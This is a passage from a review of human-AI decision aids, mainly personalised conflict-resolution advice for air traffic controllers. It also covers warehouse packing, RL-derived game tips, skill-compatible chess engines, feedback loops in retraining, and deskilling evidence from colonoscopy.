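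The experiment used two conflicts, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Each controller handled each conflict nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice (personal, group and optimised) and three levels of transparency. Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft, so Italian controllers who would have preferred to do that could not show it.

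| Scenario | Agreement ratings | What controllers generally did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised higher than personal and group | Took optimised advice as given, nudged the other two |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised higher than group | Took personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, often nudged or reversed group advice |
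| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group higher than optimised | Took personal and group advice as given, often nudged or reversed optimised advice |

In the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers changed the target separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for personal advice and 1.52 for group advice. They also rated the optimised advice as closer than the advice from their own personal models to what they would have done. This scenario therefore provides little evidence on whether people prefer advice that resembles their own decisions, because these controllers did not think the personal advice resembled theirs.

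The 134-degree conflict in Italy gave only slight evidence for conformance. Workload ratings rose as the advice became less personal, but no two kinds of advice differed significantly.

In Sweden, the personal advice did better. In the 68-degree conflict, controllers responded to it significantly faster than to group advice. They changed its separation by 0.70 miles on average, compared with 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice. In the 134-degree conflict, they changed the optimised advice significantly more than the personal or group advice.

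In three of the four scenarios, the kinds of advice that controllers agreed with most were also the ones they rated as most like their own solutions. This fits the theory of conformance but supports it only weakly. Controllers gave both ratings together, just after responding to the advice, and someone who likes a solution may easily persuade herself that she would have chosen it.

Westin and colleagues offer two reasons for the mixed results. First, the researchers had derived each personal advisory from only six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers had solved it the same way every time, but most had varied the aircraft, the direction or the separation, so they had no stable preference to copy. Second, the optimised advice in Sweden came later than most controllers' own solutions and aimed for a wider separation than in Italy. The Swedish controllers may have disliked the timing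 or the wider separation, regardless of whether the advice came from an optimiser.

Westin and colleagues write that their study demonstrated that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. This conclusion is more favourable than their results. The agreement ratings favoured personal over group advice in one scenario, personal over optimised advice in another, and optimised over personal advice in a third. The evidence from acceptance is weaker still. The main test compared all nine combinations of advice and transparency at once, so a significant result could come from either. Only two of the follow-up pairwise comparisons met the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests. Neither involved personal advice; one favoured optimised over group advice, and the other favoured the reverse.

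*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the project's design guidelines, states that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice and that shaping advice to a group's preferences has no added benefit. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the results for the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, where controllers preferred group advice to optimised advice and agreed with it about as readily as with personal advice. A group model needs far less data from each controller, so designers should not discard it on this evidence.

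### The distance controllers like to keep

The most useful finding from MAHALO may be about the distance controllers usually left between aircraft. In the recording session, the controllers seemed to fall into two clusters according to this distance. For each conflict, Westin and colleagues split them into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for.

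The groups often responded differently to the same optimised advice. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the most information on display, the closer group accepted the advice more readily and typically left the advised separation unchanged. The other group changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. In the same conflict in Sweden, where the advice aimed for 10.5 miles, the closer group reduced the distance by a median of 1.05 miles and the other group by 3.24.

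One exception was the 68-degree conflict in Italy when the display showed the least information. There, the group whose preference was further from the advice agreed with it more. These controllers saw only a line for the new heading, and may not have realised how close the aircraft would pass.

The split was exploratory, since the researchers thought of it after seeing the recordings. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four scenarios allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, ten of which show a more positive response in the closer group. The measures overlap because they come from the same people responding to the same advice, so these ten results are weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations. The pattern is still more consistent than the one found when comparing personal, group and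 optimised advice.

If it holds up, letting controllers set their preferred separation could bring much of the benefit of personal advice without a full model of each controller. But it would not cover everything a controller cares about. Cocchioni and colleagues note that the choice of aircraft seemed to matter to some controllers but not others.

### More information, more disagreement

MAHALO's lowest level of transparency showed a line for the advised heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added a sentence explaining the solution, including the separation it aimed for. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more information. They found no significant main effect of transparency, and the tendency was in the opposite direction.

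In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, increasing transparency by giving more information raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

Westin and colleagues attribute the general tendency to what controllers learned from the extra information. Suppose a controller likes to leave ten miles between aircraft. A 15-degree turn drawn as a line may look reasonable to her, but if she reads that the aircraft will pass 6.6 miles apart, she learns that the turn is smaller than she would like. As the information increased, controllers whose preference was close to the advice generally responded the same or better, while the others tended to respond worse.

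*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a similar risk for personal advice, that showing more of the reasoning may reveal that the controller's familiar solution is inefficient. This could have contributed to the fall in agreement with personal advice in Italy, though the inconsistent personal models are at least as likely a cause.

From these results, Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that highly personal advice with little transparency worked best, and that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But controllers need some way of knowing whether it is. An explanation that leads them to refuse unsuitable advice is useful even though it lowers the acceptance rate. Westin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should help people make informed decisions, and that better understanding will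 not necessarily increase acceptance. To judge an explanation properly, researchers would have to include some bad advisories and count how often controllers catch them.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested richer explanations in a separate study, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. They recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps mainly the better ones. It looked for conflict-free solutions with short routes and few changes of direction.

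Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they wanted. The researchers presented the advice in three ways:

- The "black box" display showed only the new routes and the instructions to give.
- The heat map added coloured areas showing where each aircraft could safely go.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the controller could act.

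Participants rated the black box significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays, and easier to understand than the storyboard. In interviews, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred it. They found it clear and quick to read, whereas the fuller displays took time to read and could hide other traffic. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

Experts seemed to respond more favourably to the storyboard than to the black box on a measure based on brain activity. Hurter and colleagues suggest the measure may have captured an instinctive reaction that the experts' later judgement overrode. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experts' unanimous stated preference is much better evidence.

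Both studies suggest that controllers want little explanation while resolving a conflict. But participants in the second study thought the fuller displays could help in training, where there is time to discuss why one solution is better than another and to build trust before using the tool with live traffic. Some also wanted to call up these displays on demand, which would spare them the extra reading when they already understood the advice.

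Most of the people interviewed thought the advice was of little use for conflicts between two aircraft, and might be more helpful with three or more. The MUFASA and MAHALO experiments tested only conflicts between two aircraft, which a controller can usually solve quickly herself. She may be more willing to take unfamiliar advice when she has no solution of her own.

### Experience

In Hurter and colleagues' study, experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume that theirs was better. Some were reluctant to use a solution they had not devised because they feared they could not recover quickly if something went wrong. Students were more inclined to give the advice the same weight as their own idea, and reported significantly more trust in it. They were also the most likely to say that a different solution made them doubt their own.

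Guleria and colleagues noticed a similar contrast between the two controllers whose personal models they had built. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, controller A was highly consistent and accepted another controller's solution only when it looked identical to the one A preferred. Controller B, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted A's solutions when they seemed more efficient. Guleria and colleagues asked whether conformance might matter only to experienced controllers with established habits.

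Two people are too few to establish that only veterans care about conformance, and the larger experiments do not clearly support the idea. MUFASA found the strongest benefit from conformance, although its participants averaged only two and a half years' experience. MAHALO's far more experienced controllers gave mixed results. The comparison is rough, because MUFASA replayed actual solutions while MAHALO relied on less stable personal models, but one would expect the opposite pattern if only veterans cared.

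Consistency may affect whether controllers accept personalized advice more than experience does. Models of human decisions fit consistent controllers better, so a consistent controller might accept more personalized advice than an inconsistent one, even if both wanted familiar advice equally. Westin found that experienced controllers were slightly more consistent than trainees in their broad approach to a conflict. A study that compared these groups without measuring consistency could easily mistake an effect of consistency for an effect of experience.

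### Advice that people can change

MUFASA counted an advisory as rejected even if the controller would have accepted a turn five degrees smaller. MAHALO recorded such a change as a nudge. Cocchioni and colleagues say that controllers generally appreciated the freedom to change the advice, and they think this outweighs the slight loss of performance when someone adjusts an optimal solution.

Research on forecasting suggests that people are more willing to use advice they can alter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts. People who could move a forecast by only two percentiles were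 about as willing to use the model as those who could move it by ten, which suggests that they wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily much.

This suggests that controllers might accept advice that stays fairly close to the optimum if they could make small changes to it. However, MAHALO had no version without nudging, so it did not test whether being able to nudge the advice made controllers more willing to use it. Small changes can also matter more in air traffic control than in forecasting, because a slightly smaller turn may bring the aircraft too close together. The aid would therefore have to check the controller's version as well as its own.

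Guleria, Pham and Alam generated balanced advisories, which are a different kind of compromise. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers favoured the conformal advisory most, the balanced one slightly less, and the optimal one least. This is the most direct evidence that an aid might improve on controllers' habits without losing much of their approval.

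It is still limited evidence for a working aid, because comparing three solutions side by side encourages controllers to pick a favourite. A controller who ranks the optimal solution last might well accept it if it were the only one shown.

None of these experiments gave controllers advice from a single model trained both to imitate people and to find more efficient solutions. A direct test would give the same controllers advice from a personal model, an optimised model and a jointly trained model, on conflicts that none of the models had seen. The researchers would need to match the timing of the advice, because a controller who rejects a late, wide turn in favour of an early, narrow one may simply prefer to act early.

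## Whether accepted advice improves results, and how users change

Advice improves results only when it leads the user to do something different and better. If an aid copies a controller perfectly, as in the earlier example, the controller could accept all of its advice without saving any distance. The air traffic experiments mostly measured acceptance and agreement, so the best evidence on results comes from a warehouse and from games.

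The size of an improvement depends on what researchers compare it with. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where a person does better with a computer's help than without it, from synergy, where the pair also does better than the computer alone. Telling them apart requires measuring the person, the computer and the pair. If a human controller will be in charge anyway, augmentation is enough to make a decision aid worthwhile. Measuring the computer alone still shows how much of its advantage the controller loses by rejecting or changing its advice.

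### Larger boxes for some packages

Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, get instructions from software on which items to pack in which box and in what order. The software is designed to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

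The researchers identified two reasons why workers departed from the software's instructions. Some workers knew something the software didn't and had a better solution. Others couldn't follow a complicated instruction exactly, or didn't want to. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives the example of orders with many items or unusual shapes.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box. Their new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. The algorithm combined supervised prediction with conventional optimisation and did not use RL. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, assigning each order at random to the new algorithm or the original one.

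For the packages the model had picked out, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. The effects are modest, but the evidence is strong because the experiment randomised real orders and measured how long people took. The average time saving across all packages would be smaller, since the 4.5% applies only to these packages.

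The new instructions were worse by the software's original standard. With the original algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the packages picked out, so many of the larger boxes were probably unnecessary. Miller reports that shorter delays more than make up for any rise in spending on boxes, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. This supports the idea that a slightly worse instruction can give a better result if people follow it, which is the reason for weighting advice by its chance of acceptance.

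### Tips from action values

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) used RL to find short tips for people playing a kitchen game. The player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to complete four burgers in as few steps as possible. For each burger, the workers have to chop the meat, cook it and then plate the burger. The chef is good at chopping and cooking but bad at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. The player often has to choose between giving a worker an unsuitable job and leaving that worker idle until a better one comes up.

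The researchers recorded people playing without tips and used Q-learning to calculate the value of each action under the best policy, written $Q^*$. They then scored every candidate tip on the recorded games:

$$\text{score of a tip}=\text{average over games of }\sum_t Q^*(s_t,u_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the recorded situation at step *t*, and $u_t$ is the tip's action wherever the tip applies and the player's own action everywhere else. The highest-scoring tip corrects the mistakes that worsen results the most, which may not be the most common ones. Suppose a controller turns aircraft slightly too far in 80 of 100 conflicts, wasting 0.1 miles each time, and starts the turn too late in ten, wasting two miles each time. Correcting the late starts saves 20 miles, compared with eight for correcting the excess turning.

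Then 1,317 new players played the easier version of the game, and 1,011 others played the harder one. The easier version had three rounds with all the workers. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and players had to play four more without him. The researchers randomly assigned players to see no tip, the RL tip, the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, or a tip based on how often players' actions differed from the best policy's.

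| | All workers present | After the chef left |
|---|---|---|
| RL tip | "Chef should never plate" | "Server should cook twice" |
| Earlier players' tip | "Strategically leave some workers idle" | "Server should cook once" |
| Fewest steps possible | 20 | 34 |
| Average steps in the last round, RL tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Players reaching the fewest steps, RL tip | 35% | 19% |
| Players reaching the fewest steps, other groups | 24–29% | Less than 1% |

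In both versions, players with the RL tip finished the last round significantly faster than each of the other groups. After the chef left, players without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that players with the RL tip reached in one. The frequency-based tip for these rounds, "Sous-chef should plate twice", made players slower. It was part of the best policy, but it applied to the end of the game, when there was little left to improve.

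The tips ranked differently by acceptance. After the chef left, players followed the earlier players' tip, to have the server cook once, more often than the RL tip. But players who had seen no tip had the server cook once about as often, so much of the apparent acceptance was people doing what they would have done anyway. The RL tip looked wrong because players had just learned that the server cooks slowly. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, and some players said afterwards that they had ignored it until they tried it and did better.

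These are good results for RL as a source of advice, though they come from paid online participants playing a short game. Bastani and colleagues also found that players given the RL tip picked up other parts of the best policy, including one that no tip mentioned. This suggests they were learning how the kitchen worked. But the tip stayed available until the end, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have played after losing it.

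### Moves a weaker partner can follow up

The scoring method assumes that following a tip barely changes the situations the player meets later. This assumption often fails in chess, where a strong engine's move can lead to a position that only a strong engine can play well. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who play an engine's recommended move often can't follow it up.

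To study this, they paired the strong engine Leela with a weak version of Maia, one of the models that imitate human players. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it, and they could not consult. In the other, the strong partner chose the type of piece and Maia chose the move. The researchers then replaced Leela on one of the teams with programs designed to suit a weak partner:

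- The tree program searched ahead using only Maia's evaluations and likely moves.
- The look-ahead program considered which player might make each of the next two moves, and maximised the average chance of winning.
- The fine-tuned program was a copy of Leela with further training in team games with Maia.

The look-ahead, fine-tuned and tree programs all beat Leela's team in both formats. The look-ahead program had the best result, 66.5% of the points in the coin-toss format. Yet in ordinary chess against Leela, the look-ahead program scored only 14%, the fine-tuned program 12.5% and the tree program 0.5%.

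The individual moves help explain this. The look-ahead program's moves gave up an average of 0.21 percentage points more in winning chances than Leela's did, but its partner's moves gave up 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner.

Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The fine-tuned program gave its own partner no measurable immediate benefit. A decision aid has no opponent to trick, so the chess scores probably overstate how much this approach would help a controller. The partners were also simulated, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

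The same problem can arise in air traffic control. In the running example, the controller's usual late turn is worth −7, and the early turn is worth −6 only if she sends B back to its route on time. Suppose that when she is busy she does this late, which adds three miles. If this happens with probability *q*, the early turn is worth −6 − 3*q* on average, which is worse than her usual turn when *q* is above one third.

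Standard Q-learning misses this because it values each new situation by the best action available there. To predict the controller's next action from the human model *h* instead, as suggested earlier, the designer can replace

$$\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{a'}h(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

The human model then improves the estimate of which advice will work, whether or not she likes familiar advice.

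The partner model has to resemble the actual partner. Hamade and colleagues gave the look-ahead program a generic Maia model and paired the program with 23 models of individual players. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a weakened conventional engine, about as strong as Maia but with a very different style, programs designed for Maia lost. A group model may therefore be good enough for many controllers but fail for one who works in an unusual way.

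### Moving gradually from habit to optimised advice

If people can learn to use unfamiliar advice, an aid could start with advice close to their habits and gradually offer more ambitious advice. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* suggests this for future work but does not test it. As indirect support, it cites research in other fields that found users become more satisfied the longer they use a system, and research suggesting that people adapt to AI systems that make better decisions than they do.

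One way to do this is to reduce the weight β of the KL penalty over time, but the advice may not change gradually even if β does. In the earlier example, the human model gave the early turn a probability of 2%, so β had to fall below about 0.26 before the early turn became more likely. If β starts at 1 and falls by 10% a month, an aid that shows only the most probable solution will recommend the late turn for a year and then suddenly switch to the early one. A smoother method would change the manoeuvre itself, perhaps by starting the turn 30 seconds earlier each month, with a safety check at every step.

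The kitchen game offers some evidence for and against small steps. Players who had learned never to let the server cook found it easier to accept "cook once" than "cook twice". But hardly any of those shown "cook once" then discovered the best policy. The researchers never showed them the second step, so a series of steps might still have worked. Many players accepted the larger change directly once they had seen how it affected their score. Controllers rarely see how much fuel a turn has saved, so an aid would have to show them.

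A proper test would follow controllers for months. Some would receive familiar advice throughout, some would receive optimised advice from the first day, and the rest would move gradually from familiar to optimised advice. The test should compare miles flown and safety as well as acceptance.

### Advice that ends up in the training data

Some researchers want the system to keep learning too. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues propose logging the joint decisions of controllers and AI so that both can improve. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues support a similar idea, called co-learning, but say real examples are still limited.

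If the controller accepts an early turn because the aid suggested it, the log shows her making an early turn. A model trained on these logs by behaviour cloning will then treat the turn as her own habit.

With a KL penalty, this can weaken the limit the designer set. Suppose the aid draws its advice at random from the best policy, she always follows it, and the designer periodically retrains the human model on the results. The new model matches the last round of advice, and the next penalty measures distance from that. In round *n*, the policy is

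$$\pi_n(a\mid s)\propto h(a\mid s)\,e^{nQ(s,a)/\beta}$$

where *h* is still the original human model. This is the policy the designer would have got in the first round by dividing β by *n*. In the earlier example with three solutions, an aid with β = 4 gives the best one a probability of 11% in the first round and 52% in the fourth, although nobody has changed the setting.

An aid that always shows the most probable solution would have the opposite effect. At β = 4 it recommends her usual solution every time. If she accepts these recommendations, her occasional alternatives disappear from the log, and the next model makes her choices look more consistent than they were. Rejections would slow both effects.

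Designers can reduce the problem by recording what the aid advised alongside what the controller did. They can also withhold advice in a random sample of conflicts and train the human model only on those. The original model, from before the controller had the aid, can serve as a fixed reference for measuring how much the advice has changed. According to the survey, a system that keeps learning would need continuous checks for undesired behaviour, which makes it harder to certify.

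### Telling users about the shift

A controller who believes that an aid copies her style has a reason to check its advice quickly. If the advice moves away from her habits without her knowledge, she may keep checking it just as quickly, even though that reason no longer applies. Pham and colleagues argue that people working with AI must be able to understand and anticipate its behaviour and to control it in time. A hidden shift in the advice makes all three harder, and the controller would still be responsible for the instructions she gives.

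Disclosing the shift may lower acceptance, as more information did for some of MAHALO's controllers. But an informed refusal is not a failure, as with explanations of single advisories. Employers should therefore explain the shift and get controllers' agreement before it begins. The aid could also mark advice that departs from the controller's usual solution and let her pause or reverse the shift. She doesn't need a notice every time β changes slightly.

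### When a mistake looks familiar

Familiar advice is easier to check, but it may also get less scrutiny. MUFASA's controllers responded about a second faster to their own solutions than to a colleague's, which fits either explanation. Every advisory solved the conflict, so the experiment could not show whether the controllers would have noticed a bad one.

Suppose an aid gives bad advice in 20 of 1,000 air traffic conflicts. A controller who catches 90% of unfamiliar mistakes lets two through. If the aid has learned the mistakes from her, they will look right to her, and she may catch only 30% and let 14 through. She might have made some of them without the aid, but when it appears to agree with her, she loses a chance to reconsider. An independent safety check can catch mistakes that bring aircraft too close together, but not poor choices that break no rule.

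Reliance may also weaken people's ability to work alone. The survey cites research that found highly automated cockpits can harm pilots' cognitive skills, and suggests that controllers might need regular extra training for the same reason.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the colon with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun routinely using AI to help find growths. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those performed before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of those performed afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for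 the fall. Patients' age and sex also affected detection, but AI exposure was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that included both.

The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One or two people are therefore unlikely to have caused it. But the study was observational and covered only one AI system. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. For example, the patients examined without AI before its introduction may have differed from those examined without it afterwards in ways that age and sex don't capture.

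Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become used to the software pointing out adenomas and looked less carefully when it was off, rather than losing the ability to recognise them. Romańczyk only speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025, in *Fortune*). The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it is weak evidence about personalised advice because this AI helped doctors find adenomas and did not imitate their decisions.

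Evidence from chess suggests that relying on AI can have different effects. When people first played in partnership with engines, the engine was meant to calculate while the person supplied strategic judgement. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* concludes from tournament evidence that AI has partly replaced players' skills and partly complemented them.

### Whether adjustment and monitoring are enough

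One way to address these risks is to let people change the advice. The forecasting experiments described earlier suggest that people like having some control, but not that they use it to catch mistakes.

Users' changes to advice can also make results worse. Alibaba's workers were sometimes right to depart from the software's advice, but their changes slowed packing overall. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where staff can override an algorithm's prices. Their results suggest that overrides can harm the firm's performance, and that the firm should prevent them for products where it expects the algorithm to do particularly well. A controller must keep the right to refuse advice, because she may know about a danger that the software has missed. But the designers can record the results of each kind of change, then improve the aid where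 her changes help and discuss them with her where they don't.

The other reply is to monitor outcomes. Researchers found the fall in colonoscopy by counting the results of procedures that doctors still performed without AI. It would have been very hard to see in one doctor's record. A hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures from before the change and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study averaged 76 per doctor in total.

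Serious mistakes in air traffic control are much rarer than missed adenomas, so waiting for them would be slow and dangerous. Simulator sessions with deliberately bad advice would work better. If a controller went from catching 90% of the bad advice to catching 60%, about 30 bad advisories before and 30 after would usually be enough to detect the drop. But she would probably be more alert in a test than on an ordinary shift.

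Another common proposal is regular practice without the aid, which experts recommended after the colonoscopy study, according to The Decoder. But the doctors in that study still did some colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. Occasional unaided work may therefore not be enough. Planned practice with feedback on what the doctor missed might do better, though the study did not test it.

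Monitoring also needs a record of how well people worked before they had the aid. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 32% of patients. That is 3.6 percentage points above the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced, but 9.6 points above the 22.4% they later found when working without it. The second comparison makes the AI look nearly three times as useful only because the doctors now do worse without it.
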